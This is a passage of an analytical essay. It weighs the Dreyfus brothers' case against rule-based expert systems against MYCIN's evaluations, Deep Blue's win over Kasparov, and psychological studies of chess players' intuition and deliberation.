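# The Dreyfus Brothers' 2005 Argument That Rule-Based Systems Cannot Match Experts

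## Expert systems and what their builders claimed

In *Peripheral Vision* (2005), an article in *Organization Studies*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, argue that rule-based computer programs cannot capture expertise in general or medical expertise in particular. They reason that experts respond to a situation immediately and without reflection, and that this intuitive judgment is the hallmark of an expert. They name as their opponents knowledge engineers, who build such programs by drawing rules out of specialists and turning those rules into code.

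A rule-based system reaches its conclusions by applying if-then rules that people have written to facts that a user supplies. An expert system is a rule-based system meant to do a specialist's job, such as diagnosing an infection. Work on expert systems began in the mid-1960s, when Joshua Lederberg and Edward Feigenbaum started building DENDRAL at Stanford, a program that inferred the structure of organic molecules from the output of a mass spectrometer. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* says that DENDRAL was the first AI program to emphasise specialised knowledge over general methods of problem solving, and that Feigenbaum probably coined the term "knowledge engineering". MYCIN grew out of DENDRAL in the 1970s. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, built it with the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and the physicians Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline to advise doctors on antibiotics,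 first for bacterial infections of the blood and later for meningitis. MYCIN is a good program to judge the builders by because they tested it formally and wrote at length about what went wrong.

### How a rule leads to a diagnosis

By 1978 MYCIN had about 500 rules. One of them, which van Melle prints in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, applies when an organism is negative on the Gram stain (a dye test that divides bacteria into two broad groups), is rod-shaped, and grows without oxygen. In that case, there is "suggestive evidence (.6)" that the organism is a bacteroides. The .6 is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

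Suppose a doctor consults the program about a patient whose blood culture has grown an unknown organism. To identify the organism, the program retrieves the rules that draw conclusions about identity, including this one, and checks their conditions. If a condition is still open, it looks for other rules that could settle it, and if those fail it prints a question for the doctor. The builders called this backward chaining because it works from a possible conclusion back to the data. Suppose the doctor is certain of the stain and the shape but gives a certainty of only 0.8 that the organism grows without oxygen. The program takes the lowest of the three values and, by the arithmetic in *Rule Certainty Factors*, multiplies it by the rule's own factor, which gives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 in favour of bacteroides. Other rules can raise or lower that figure. A further rule, in Shortliffe's *Details of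 the Consultation System*, leads from bacteroides to a list of five drugs, with clindamycin and chloramphenicol at the top.

The factors came from the specialists. The builders asked them how much more strongly they would believe a conclusion once they knew the premises, and in terms of probability the answer approximates

CF ≈ (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)),

where h is the conclusion and e the evidence. It is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If a doctor's belief in h stands at 0.2, a factor of 0.6 removes six tenths of the remaining 0.8 and brings the belief to 0.68. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of their 1984 book on the project, the builders concede that this justification was flawed, since the numbers mixed how likely an infection was with how dangerous it would be to leave it untreated. In practice the flaw seems to have done little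 harm. Two members of the group varied the factors over a wide range, and *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that MYCIN's decisions barely changed. The content of the rules did most of the work.

### Where the rules were supposed to come from

In *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, a web text from about 1997, Dreyfus and Dreyfus quote Feigenbaum at length on what specialists know. He says they know the facts of their field, which are in the textbooks, and also "working rules of thumb", or heuristics, which come from experience and make the difference between an expert and a beginner. The knowledge engineer has to get these rules out of the specialist and program them. If Feigenbaum is right, the brothers write, a computer programmed with a specialist's rules should do at least as well as the specialist, because it can apply rules to a mass of facts faster and more accurately than a person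 can.

Specialists often cannot state the rules they supposedly follow. Feigenbaum answered that the rules have become automatic. When we learned to tie our shoes, we had to think hard about each step. After years of practice that knowledge is "compiled", a word he took from computing, where a compiler turns instructions that a programmer can read into code that a machine can run. On his account, we still follow the steps but no longer need to pay attention to them. This hypothesis is reasonable and explains how people can perform a task they can no longer describe. It is also hard to refute by interviewing experts, because any rule they state counts in its favor and any failure to state one can be put down to compilation. Feigenbaum acknowledged that when he suggested a rule in these interviews, the expert would agree and then add that anyone who had seen enough patients would know it was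 not true after all, at which point "knowledge threatens to become ten thousand special cases".

The MYCIN team's experience was more encouraging. Cohen and Axline found chained rules easy to understand and criticise, and van Melle reports that some experts thought writing down their rules had made their decisions more consistent. This is evidence that specialists can produce rules that work, but it does not show that they had been following those rules all along. A specialist who becomes more consistent after writing his rules down was presumably not following them very closely before.

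MYCIN's builders write in *The Problem of Evaluation* that they never intended the program to simulate human problem solving in any formal way. In *Major Lessons* they claim that rules are sufficient to produce a program that reasons "at the level of an expert", whatever goes on in the expert's head. This is the strongest form of the knowledge engineers' position because it can hold even if Feigenbaum is wrong about how experts think. The 2005 article argues from a premise about how experts think to a conclusion about what rule-based programs can capture. Someone who claims only that rules are sufficient can accept the premise and still ask to see the test results.

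### The measured record

The first two evaluations of MYCIN covered blood infections. Each used 15 cases, and each time the specialists approved of about 75 percent of the program's advice. The builders were disappointed because they had wanted 90 percent. But the judges knew they were grading a computer, and nobody knew what score a human specialist would get. One judge objected that the computer had no adequate sense of how sick the patient was: "You'd have to see a patient like this in order to judge."

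Yu, Fagan and colleagues removed both problems in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, which first appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford (five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student) each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists then graded all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program.

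The judges found 65 percent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5 percent, ranging from 42.5 to 62.5, and the student got 30. A majority of the judges accepted MYCIN's treatment in seven of the ten cases, compared with an average of 4.4 for the faculty. MYCIN covered every treatable organism, as did only three of the five faculty members.

MYCIN led the best faculty member by two ratings out of eighty. The statistical test that Yu and colleagues report rules out the possibility that all ten prescribers were equally good, which is unsurprising because they included a student. It does not by itself establish that MYCIN was better than the specialists. It is safer to conclude that MYCIN did as well as the Stanford faculty on ten cases. A later analysis in *The Problem of Evaluation* also found that any two judges would disagree about whether a prescription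 was acceptable roughly four times in ten. When the analysts graded the judges' own treatments in the same way, half of the judges scored above MYCIN, though seeing the list of other people's prescriptions may have helped them.

The study has two further limits that matter to the dispute with the Dreyfus brothers. First, everyone in it worked from a summary, so someone else had already examined the patient and decided which findings to record. If expertise lies largely in seeing what matters in a situation, much of that work was done before the test began, which may have handicapped the doctors more than the program. Second, *From Socrates to Expert Systems* claims that a computer cannot rival "the very experts" whose rules it applies. None of the Stanford prescribers had worked on MYCIN, so the study did not test that claim in its literal form. The result is still awkward for the brothers.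 Their web text calls the performance of programs like MYCIN impressive within narrow areas but does not discuss the evaluation.

The builders themselves insisted that their systems were narrow. *Major Lessons* describes their method as suited to problems with a fixed set of possible answers, a small vocabulary and a single snapshot of data. It adds that experts should need time to reason about the problem, so that their solutions "are not instantaneous". The Dreyfus brothers define expertise by the immediate response, so to some extent the two sides were talking about different tasks.

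Programs that tried to cover much more of medicine did less well. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, tested the commercial internal medicine programs Dxplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR. Ten expert clinicians wrote up 105 difficult cases from real patients, and each program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses for each case. The programs' proportions of correct diagnoses ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. On average, the programs suggested less than half of the diagnoses that the experts thought reasonable, and most of their suggestions were irrelevant. They also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had missed but considered relevant on seeing them. Berner and colleagues concluded that the programs were for physicians who could tell the useful suggestions from the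 rest.

That describes a useful assistant that still needs an expert beside it, which fits the brothers' view better than the MYCIN result does. But it is weaker evidence against rules than it looks. The programs were scored against the experts' own judgments, so the figures do not show how an unaided doctor would have scored on the same terms. Also, not all the programs were strictly rule-based. QMR descended from a program that ranked diseases by a scoring scheme instead of chains of if-then rules. The study therefore tests the broader project of writing medical knowledge into a computer by hand.

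### Why the programs went unused

No hospital ever used MYCIN routinely. The reasons its builders give in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* have little to do with the quality of its advice. A consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. The doctor had to find a terminal and answer 50 or 60 typed questions, many of them asking for laboratory results that were already on other Stanford computers. Most physicians were content with how they chose antibiotics and felt no need for help. Axline and Yu were leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules was hard to find, and machines that could run the program were expensive. *Artificial Intelligence Based Approaches to Identify Molecular Determinants of Exceptional Health*, a much later workshop report, attributes the failure to legal concerns as well as data entry. *Major Lessons* does mention that a physician who acts on advice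 without understanding it may be negligent, but the builders' own account gives far more weight to the practical obstacles.

Their next program, ONCOCIN, suggests that they were right about those. It helped doctors manage chemotherapy, took five to seven minutes at the terminal, and replaced a form that they would otherwise have filled in by hand. It went into limited use in Stanford's cancer clinic in May 1981. Apart from convenience, it had the advantage that most of its rules came from treatment protocols already on paper, so the knowledge engineers had much less to extract from experts.

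*Major Lessons* calls extracting rules from specialists the critical bottleneck in building expert systems. Attempts to let specialists enter their rules without a knowledge engineer largely failed. First versions of rules tended to be too general, and specialists found them easier to correct when looking at a particular case than in the abstract. The rules were also hard to maintain. Active work on MYCIN stopped in 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made its advice out of date. A new rule could make the program mishandle cases it had previously got right, so the builders recommended keeping a library of old cases and rerunning them after every change.

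In about 1997 the brothers wrote in *From Socrates to Expert Systems* that the expert-systems companies had "almost all gone out of business". They give no causes, but the remark comes just after their argument that experts do not follow rules, so a reader may take the failures as confirming the argument. MYCIN's history shows that this inference is unsafe, since a program can give good advice and still find no users. The costs of expert systems do lend the brothers some support, however. If specialists had a finished set of rules in their heads, extracting them should have become routine with practice. If they have something closer to a store of cases, one would expect slow extraction and endless exceptions, which is roughly what the builders describe. That doesn't settle the question, because medical knowledge is large and changes quickly whichever side is right.

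### The brothers' case from 1980 to 2005

The brothers' argument began with a practical concern about training, not with expert systems. They first set it out in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980), a short report for the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, with examples from flying, chess and foreign languages. They argued that learners begin with abstract rules and come to depend increasingly on concrete experience, which reversed the usual view that skill grows more abstract as it improves. The stages in the report were novice, competence, proficiency, expertise and mastery. Their book *Mind over Machine* (1986) developed the model and used it to challenge the claims people were making for computers. In the later versions, an "advanced beginner" stage follows the novice, and expertise is the fifth and highest stage.

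The 2005 article restates a position that was about twenty years old, and the expert systems industry it criticized had mostly disappeared. In the abstract, Dreyfus and Dreyfus still argue against the knowledge engineers by name, but they end by warning that bureaucratic societies may lose expertise by relying too much on "calculative rationality", their term for reasoning that applies rules to the separate elements of a situation. They add that the best way to avoid mistakes is to take responsibility for them when they happen, rather than try to prevent them with foolproof rules.

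## The brothers' argument from five stages of skill

The brothers' case against expert systems rests on their view that adults learning a skill start with rules and leave them behind as they gain experience. If people instead became experts by acquiring better rules, a knowledge engineer could capture their expertise by collecting those rules. In their web text, Dreyfus and Dreyfus illustrate their account with a driver and a chess player. In a summary in *Education Theory Made Practical*, the physicians Haber, Cherney and Weygandt say the 2005 article uses the same two examples and adds medical ones. The driving example is easier to follow, especially the case of a driver taking a curved motorway exit.

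### A driver learns to take the exit

A novice has no feel for cars, so the instructor starts with something anyone can recognise, such as the number on the speedometer. The brothers call this a context-free feature. The instructor attaches a rule to it, such as shifting into second gear when the needle points to ten. The novice applies the rule "like a computer following a program" and stays emotionally detached, because he can blame the rule if things go wrong. The rule can fail. Stuart Dreyfus (2004) points out in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* that a car will stall if the driver shifts too soon on a hill. The novice also already understands some things without rules. Rousse and Dreyfus (2021) observe in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* that nobody gives a learner a rule for working out that the things in a mirror are behind the car.

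After some practice, the advanced beginner can hear that an engine is straining and can tell a drunk driver from an impatient one. The brothers call such cues situational aspects. They think a learner picks them up from examples and that no list of features can replace those examples. The instructor can now say "shift down when the motor sounds like it's straining", which would have meant nothing to the novice. But the learner still decides by following instructions and remains detached.

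By the third stage there is too much to notice, and driving becomes exhausting. The competent driver copes by choosing a plan. On the exit, he plans to get round the curve safely, so he attends to his speed rather than his gears. He considers his speed, the road surface and how much of a hurry he is in, concludes that he is going too fast, and must decide whether to ease off the accelerator, lift his foot altogether or brake. No instructor could have given him a rule for choosing the plan, because there are more situations than anyone can name. The choice is his own, so he is relieved if he gets round and shaken if he starts to skid.

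The brothers believe that people learn through these feelings. Success strengthens the response that led to it, failure weakens it, and a learner who stays detached never gets past competence. Stuart Dreyfus cites Patricia Benner's research on student nurses, which found that trainees who resisted involvement stagnated and eventually burned out trying to keep track of all the rules. He also considers the objection that this is backwards, since beginners ought to be keen and experts detached. He replies that a beginner's keenness is only motivation. The involvement that matters is an emotional stake in one's own choice, and a beginner following rules has not made a choice. Benner's finding is suggestive, but trainees who are doing well may also find it easier to care about the work, so the cause could run in either direction.

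The proficient driver comes to the same curve in the rain and feels "in the seat of his pants" that he is going too fast. He no longer has to choose what to pay attention to, but he still uses rules to decide what to do. The brothers say good responses take longer to learn because there are far more ways to respond to a situation than to see it.

The expert driver's foot simply lifts off the accelerator and puts the right pressure on the brake. Experience has divided "too fast on a curve" into many finer situations, each with its own response. The expert is involved in deciding as well as in seeing. In chess, the brothers class a strong club player as competent, a master as proficient, and an international master or grandmaster as expert. They had one international master, Julio Kaplan, play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read aloud to him, and he more than held his own against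 a slightly weaker master. This suggests that fast play needs little conscious analysis, but it doesn't show what Kaplan's brain was doing unconsciously, and Feigenbaum had claimed that experts use their rules unconsciously.

The medical experts in the 2005 article are mainly surgeons. Haber and colleagues report that surgeons must act quickly, with little time to deliberate. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, had already listed surgeons among people who cope with familiar kinds of situation without being aware of solving problems. Surgeons are a convenient choice because, like drivers, they work with their hands and under time pressure. The expert systems in dispute advised on diagnosis and drugs, where a physician can often stop and think.

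### The argument in steps

The argument against expert systems, as it appears in the web text, goes roughly like this:

1. Experts respond to a situation by recognising it as one of tens of thousands of kinds they can tell apart, each with its own response. They do not apply rules.
2. When a knowledge engineer asks experts for their rules, they can only recall the ones they learned as beginners.
3. The knowledge engineer programs those rules.
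4. A computer can apply them faster and more accurately than a human beginner, and so do better than the beginner, but it lacks the expert's store of experience.
5. The resulting program is therefore "at best competent".

This explains well why experts who are asked for rules give examples and exceptions. On the brothers' account, Feigenbaum's "ten thousand special cases" were the expertise he was looking for.

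The claim that experts can only recall beginners' rules is much less convincing. MYCIN's specialists corrected their first rules by looking at particular cases, so the corrected rules were no longer the ones from the textbook. If MYCIN had contained only what a student knows, its prescriptions probably would not have won approval more than twice as often as the medical student's.

A bigger problem with the conclusion is that, as MYCIN's builders maintained, a program made of hand-written rules might match experts' results even if experts don't use rules. An experienced cook can tell by looking and prodding that a roast is done. A beginner with a thermometer and a table of temperatures can do about as well, although the table doesn't describe anything the cook does. Rules can also come from sources other than an expert's memory, such as published research or trial and error on old cases. The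 brothers' argument is about rules extracted from experts, so they need a further argument to support their conclusion that "no amount of rules and facts" can capture what an expert knows.

### How experts deliberate, and what to do about mistakes

The brothers accept that experts think, but they distinguish two kinds of thinking. Calculative rationality is the rule-bound reasoning of the first three stages. When experts have time, they use deliberative rationality, stepping back from an intuition to ask whether it is a good one. They do this to avoid tunnel vision. Suppose a doctor takes a patient's first symptom as a sign of flu. It is then natural to read the second symptom as flu too, and after a few more the doctor may have a quite different picture from a colleague who began with another reasonable guess. The remedy is to try seeing the case another way or to ask the colleague. In the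 2005 abstract, Dreyfus and Dreyfus insist that deliberation is meant to improve intuition, not replace it.

Haber and colleagues object that the model includes too little about this effortful thinking, which physicians often need when a case is complicated or atypical. The brothers accept that the traditional picture of reasoning from rules is accurate for an expert "facing an unfamiliar situation". They seem not to notice how much this concedes, since in medicine an unfamiliar situation is often the reason for calling in a specialist.

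The brothers' advice about mistakes comes from their account of the competent stage. A driver in a hurry might overtake dangerously and avoid a crash only because the other driver reacts quickly. He could adopt a stricter rule about overtaking, but the brothers think this would make him timid and he would never be more than competent. Or he could accept how bad it felt, without asking what went wrong or why, and let the experience change how he responds next time. Stuart Dreyfus recommends going over one's performance move by move to let the mistakes "sink in", without analysing them.

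This may be good advice for someone who wants to become an expert. The abstract's stronger claim, that taking responsibility is the best way to avoid mistakes, is doubtful as a hospital policy. The patient suffers from the surgeon's mistake, and only the surgeon learns from it. A hospital can give a rule to everyone on the ward by the next morning, including the many who are not experts. Trials of checklists can measure whether such rules prevent more harm than they cause.

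The brothers extend this worry to institutions when they warn about bureaucratic societies. When several people share a decision, they want explicit reasons that they can check one at a time. But according to the brothers, experts lose interest in isolated elements as they gain experience, and are no better than anyone else at assessing them. Their example is a ballistics expert who has seen thousands of bullets and is certain which gun fired a particular one. A jury would disregard him if he said only that he was certain, so he has to talk about individual marks and principles, and the courts come to prefer witnesses who are good at giving reasons over those who are good at ballistics. The brothers add that judges rarely explain their own choice of precedents.

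The jury has a point, though, because it cannot tell a sound intuition from a confident mistake by listening to the witness. The brothers would prefer it to consider his past record, which seems sensible if someone has recorded how often he was right. But if a good record is enough for an expert who can't explain himself, it should also be enough for a program that reaches its answers in the wrong way.

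### What they forecast

Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1984) made their boldest forecast in the magazine article *Mindless Machines*: "No program using rules extracted from experts will ever surpass those experts." As evidence, they cited a test of the diagnostic program Internist-I on 19 patients with 43 confirmed diagnoses between them. The program missed 18 of the diagnoses, a team of hospital clinicians missed 15, and a committee of medical experts missed 8.

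The web text of about 1997 repeats that expert systems are never as good as experts. In a bracketed passage, Dreyfus and Dreyfus also predict that AI researchers will give up on building intelligence out of "rules and features" before the end of the twentieth century. Researchers could do so even if the method worked, for instance because funding ran out or they found a better method. The 2005 abstract gives no date, and its "cannot" is a claim about what is possible, not about what researchers will do.

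The brothers allow that rule-based programs can be useful and can outdo beginners. Their objection does not cover machines that learn in some other way, so it does not predict that machines will never be experts. They leave "capture" undefined. A test could refute their claim if the word means getting results as good as an expert's, but not if it means reproducing the way an expert knows things. In the second sense, though, the claim gives a hospital no reason to reject a program that prescribes well.

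### Deep Blue

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996, then beat him by 3.5 games to 2.5 in May 1997. It chose its moves by searching ahead through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own next moves, and so on. No computer could follow every line to the end of the game. The programmer Arthur Samuel had calculated that this would take billions upon billions of centuries even for checkers, a much simpler game. Deep Blue therefore stopped its search partway and used an evaluation function to score the positions it had reached, based on features that people had chosen, such as the number of pieces on each side and the safety of the king.

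The program then worked backwards from the scores. It assumed that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for Deep Blue, so in the simplest case, with one move and one reply,

value of a move = the lowest score that any reply can lead to,

and it played the move with the highest value. Suppose that capturing a pawn leads to a score of +1 after one reply and −3 after another, while a quiet move leads to +0.2 or +0.5. The capture is worth −3 and the quiet move +0.2, so the program leaves the pawn alone. Something like this unsettled Kasparov in the second game. He offered a pawn that he expected a computer to grab, and Deep Blue went on with its own attack. Hoekenga (2007), in *Mind over Machine*, a thesis that shares its title with the brothers' book, writes that this looked "eerily human" to Kasparov and many of those watching.

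Deep Blue examined about 200 million possibilities a second, but its builders had improved its chess knowledge as well as its speed. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account of the rematch, reports that IBM hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to work full-time on testing and developing the machine's chess knowledge. Murray Campbell, one of the builders, told AI Business in *25 Years Ago Today* that they had doubled its speed and "added a lot more knowledge about chess". Because they changed both between the matches, the results do not show how much each contributed.

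The match between Deep Blue and Kasparov shows that a program with hand-written chess knowledge could compete with the best player in the world, which is far above "at best competent". It does not prove that Deep Blue was the better player, because the match had only six games and Kasparov resigned the second in a position he could have drawn. If he had drawn it and the other games had gone the same way, the match would have ended 3–3.

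### Does the reply save the claim?

Hubert Dreyfus replied the day after the match, on the American television programme NewsHour. He said that chess is "a completely isolated domain", cut off from the rest of human life and therefore completely formalizable, so a fast enough computer can calculate its way to a win. Everyday life is not like that, and he saw no reason to think the victory would change how badly computers did there. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, also on the programme, accused him of moving the goalposts after once being sure that no machine could play chess. Dreyfus denied this, saying he had only reported that no computer in 1965 could play even amateur chess, and had maintained from the beginning that a computer could in principle play at world champion level. MIT Technology Review's *Intelligent Machines* nonetheless describes Deep Blue's win as "obliterating" his prediction.

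The 1984 article doesn't fully support either of them. Dreyfus and Dreyfus never say that a computer will not beat the world champion. They do say that it once seemed a powerful computer could readily do what chess grandmasters do, but that they have become convinced most expertise depends on human qualities no machine can mimic. That is hard to reconcile with having always held that chess was an easy case in principle.

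The distinction between closed and open domains is real. A chess player can see every relevant fact on the board, the rules determine which moves are possible, and nobody disputes a checkmate. A physician has to decide which facts to look for and may never find out whether another treatment would have worked better.

But if the brothers use the distinction to dismiss a computer's victory in a closed domain as evidence about expertise, they must dismiss its defeats too. In 1984 they counted chess and checkers programs as expert systems. They cited, as part of their evidence that such systems fall short, the international master David Levy's recent win over the best chess program by four games to none. *Why Symbolic AI Failed*, a lecture Hubert Dreyfus gave eight months after Deep Blue's win (1998), still used Samuel's checkers program as an example of how rules fall short. Computers later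 solved checkers completely, according to *Watson Still Can’t Think* (2011).

The brothers could also answer that Deep Blue won by searching rather than by following a grandmaster's rules. That is partly true, and it protects their account of how people play, since no human looks at 200 million possibilities a second. But it also narrows their forecast to the claim that rules taken from experts will not beat those experts unless the programmer adds something to make up for the rules' weaknesses, which programmers are free to do.

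Hubert Dreyfus also cannot object that Deep Blue got expert results without real expertise, because he told NewsHour he was willing to accept that "it's the performance that counts", as long as the performance was in the everyday world. His argument then depends on which domains are closed, and medicine is only partly closed. MYCIN's task was closer to chess than to examining a patient, since it chose from a fixed list of organisms and drugs using findings that someone else had already written down. The reply therefore supports the brothers' claim best for the part of a doctor's work that comes before there are findings to enter into a computer.

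## What studies of human experts show

The brothers' argument starts from the psychological claim that experts normally act without calculating. Psychologists have tested this mainly on chess players, because a player's Elo rating measures skill by results. Beginners rate below 1000 and grandmasters above 2500. A chess program can also grade each move more precisely than anyone can grade the decisions of a nurse or a manager.

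### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI and a longtime opponent of Hubert Dreyfus, agreed with him that experts act quickly on intuition and often cannot explain how. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), Simon explains this intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". We recognise a friend without knowing which features we used, and we couldn't describe those features well enough for a stranger to pick the friend out. Similarly, when a doctor notices symptoms, a diagnosis comes to mind, followed by what the doctor knows about treating it.

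Simon held that a program could do this with "productions", if-then pairs in which a familiar pattern triggers an action or a piece of knowledge. MYCIN's rules have roughly this form, and Simon lists MYCIN among the programs that describe how experts diagnose, though its builders claimed less for it. His theory gives a reason to think that a program could hold an expert's knowledge. But if experts have no conscious access to the cues they use, knowledge engineers can't get those cues by interviewing them.

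In chess, the patterns are "chunks", small groups of pieces that a player has often seen together. Gobet and Chassy explain in *Expertise and Intuition* (2009) that a player who recognises a certain pawn formation near the king may think at once of sacrificing a bishop. The brothers objected that a position contains several chunks, each of which may suggest a different move, and that Simon does not explain how the player chooses between them. They believed that an expert stores the position as "an unanalyzable whole".

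Fernand Gobet, a psychologist who worked with Simon, and his colleague Philippe Chassy partly accept this. In their theory, when a player meets a chunk often, it grows into a "template", a larger structure with slots for the details that vary. Their program CHREST uses templates to assemble a picture of the whole position from its parts. Their theory also includes look-ahead search, the method Deep Blue used. In *Three Views on Expertise*, Gobet (2017) estimates that a person can search perhaps ten positions a minute. At that speed a player has to be very selective, and in Gobet's account players rely on recognition for much of the selection.

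### Chess players with more and less time

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published the classic study in 1946. He showed chess players a position and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. Players at every level searched selectively, and the best of them turned quickly to good moves, though they spent about three minutes on average studying the position before they proposed a move. The brothers can cite how quickly the strongest players focused on good moves, and Gobet can cite the searching they did afterward. Asking people to think aloud probably encourages them to deliberate, so the study is better evidence that experts can search than that they usually do.

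The brothers' own evidence is weaker because it comes from an informal demonstration with one player, Julio Kaplan, who added spoken numbers while playing at five seconds a move. Nobody compared his moves with how he would have played undisturbed. Gobet and Chassy object that the brothers do not say how much weaker his opponent was, or whether the odd setting put the opponent off. They cite a controlled experiment by Robbins and colleagues (1995) in which a second task that occupied the players' working memory made their moves substantially worse. That experiment used positions that required precise calculation, so the brothers could reply that Kaplan won by judging positions well. Gobet and Chassy doubt this, because nearly every game between masters requires exact calculation at some point.

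A better test of fast judgment came much later. In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) showed 56 positions for five seconds each to 63 players, from candidate masters to some of the best in the world. Eight had ratings of at least 2700, when only 39 people in the world did. The players rated who stood better on a seven-point scale, from −3 (decisive advantage for Black) to +3 (decisive advantage for White), and the researchers compared their answers with a chess program's. The average error fell from 1.58 points among candidate masters to 1.17 among world-class players. Rating accounted for 44 percent of the differences between players in accuracy, and the stronger players took no longer to answer.

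This is good evidence that stronger players see more in five seconds. It is weaker evidence that they see the whole position well. The researchers chose eight positions for each point on the scale, so someone who answered "equal" every time, without looking at the board, would have had an average error of

(3 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3) / 7 ≈ 1.71.

Candidate masters, who are very strong players by ordinary standards, did only slightly better than that. The world-class players cut the error by about a third. Even they get only a useful first impression in five seconds and still have a lot to find out.

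Chassy and colleagues also tried to test whether players form that impression all at once, as the brothers believe, or build it up from chunks. They reasoned that if players build it from chunks, crowded boards should be harder. Players did make larger errors with about 25 pieces on the board than with about 16 (1.50 against 1.31). But this does little to settle the question, because the brothers say that experts learn to tell apart a huge number of situations, and with more pieces there are more situations to confuse.

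To test what chess players gain by thinking for longer, Moxley and colleagues (2012) gave them five minutes for each position and compared the first move they mentioned with the one they finally chose. Vidulich and Tsang (2026) report in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* that both the stronger group (average rating 2194) and the weaker group (1836) improved on their first idea, especially in difficult positions. The stronger players kept their first move 73 percent of the time in easy positions and 22 percent of the time in difficult ones. Players had already looked the position over before mentioning a move, so the comparison may understate what thinking adds.

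Players' first ideas seem to get better with skill. When Raab et al. repeated an earlier experiment on first options with somewhat lower-rated players, the first option no longer had a clear advantage in quality.

Vidulich and Tsang then studied players much stronger than Moxley's, 20 grandmasters who had played both a standard and a blitz tournament at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands in 1998 or 1999. They had about three minutes a move in the standard tournament and 7.5 seconds in the blitz tournament. Vidulich and Tsang used a chess program to measure how far each move fell short of the best one available, in units of roughly one pawn. The average loss per move rose from 0.20 in standard play to 0.38 in blitz, and 18 of the 20 players did worse in blitz. Each player faced the same opponents in both tournaments, so weaker opposition can't explain the difference.

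They also examined eleven world championship matches, in which each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves. As the deadline approached, the players moved faster and made worse mistakes. After it passed, they slowed down and their mistakes became less serious. But when they had plenty of time, their quick moves were better on average than their slow ones, presumably because they moved quickly when the position was easy. This resembles the brothers' description of how experts normally act.

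Vidulich and Tsang conclude that intuition cannot be the primary basis of expertise. Their results show that deliberation matters a good deal at the highest level, but it is harder to establish that intuition is not primary. Even in blitz, the program found no better move for 73 percent of the grandmasters' moves, compared with 80 percent at the slower pace. An earlier study by Burns found that results in blitz tournaments accounted for up to 81 percent of the variation in players' ordinary ratings. That figure can mislead, because the players' ranking would stay the same if blitz made everyone worse by the same amount.

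Whether a drop in performance counts as large depends on the comparison. Simon thought that a master's rapid play against many opponents at once was "only a little weaker" than tournament play. When Kasparov played teams of masters simultaneously, his performance fell from a rating of 2750 to 2646. He was still a grandmaster by a wide margin, but critics whom Vidulich and Tsang cite calculated that a player of that strength would have ranked about 60th in the world. Players at high speed therefore keep most of what separates a grandmaster from a club player, but not what makes a world champion.

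### The 2018 exchange

In 2018 Gobet wrote in the *Journal of Expertise* that the brothers claimed experts "do not carry out search nor use analytical thinking". He added that the brothers had ignored De Groot's evidence, and that historians would one day have to explain how such a theory became so influential.

In *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, Stuart Dreyfus and the philosopher B. Scot Rousse (2018) called this a caricature. They point out that the sentence in *Mind over Machine* begins with a qualification: "When things are proceeding normally, experts don't solve problems and don't make decisions". The book also has a section on deliberation, in which a chess master examines sequences of moves and then judges the resulting positions intuitively. Stuart had also discussed De Groot in a 1982 paper, where he argued that looking ahead works in chess because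 a player can read an imagined position as fully as a real one, so chess players' habits are no guide to other experts. He thought calculation was "not crucial" even in chess, since strong masters still play at expert level with ten seconds a move.

In *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*, Gobet (2018) answered that the texts contradict each other. According to the same book, an expert's deliberation "does not require calculative problem solving", and consciously using calculative rationality returns an expert to the level of a novice or, at best, a competent performer. Yet the book also says that a chess master may calculate. At least one of De Groot's positions was a normal situation that reminded several players of openings they knew, and the players searched there too.

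Dreyfus and Rousse are right that Gobet's summary was too blunt, since it gives no hint that the book describes a master working through variations. Gobet's charge of contradiction is also only partly fair. The brothers use "calculative rationality" to mean applying rules, and a player can look several moves ahead without applying rules if he judges the final position intuitively. Gobet treats looking ahead and applying rules as the same thing. The brothers contributed to the confusion by using "calculation" for both and never saying clearly when an expert should do each.

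On the evidence, Gobet has the better case. The 1982 paper shows that Stuart Dreyfus knew De Groot's work, but he and Rousse concede that the discussion does not appear in *Mind over Machine*, where most readers would look for it. Grandmasters' average loss per move nearly doubles in blitz, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that calculation is not crucial. The word "normally" also needs an independent test, because if every case in which an expert stops to calculate counts as abnormal, no experiment could show that the brothers are wrong.

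Stuart's warning about generalising from chess is a good one, but it also weakens the brothers' own evidence, because they relied on chess. According to Vidulich and Tsang, Moulton and colleagues regard the ability to switch from automatic to effortful thinking as a hallmark of expertise in surgery, the brothers' main medical example. A surgeon may chat through a routine operation and fall silent when something looks odd. The brothers' account covers the automatic work better than it covers the switch to effortful thinking.

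### Are there stages, and can experts state their rules?

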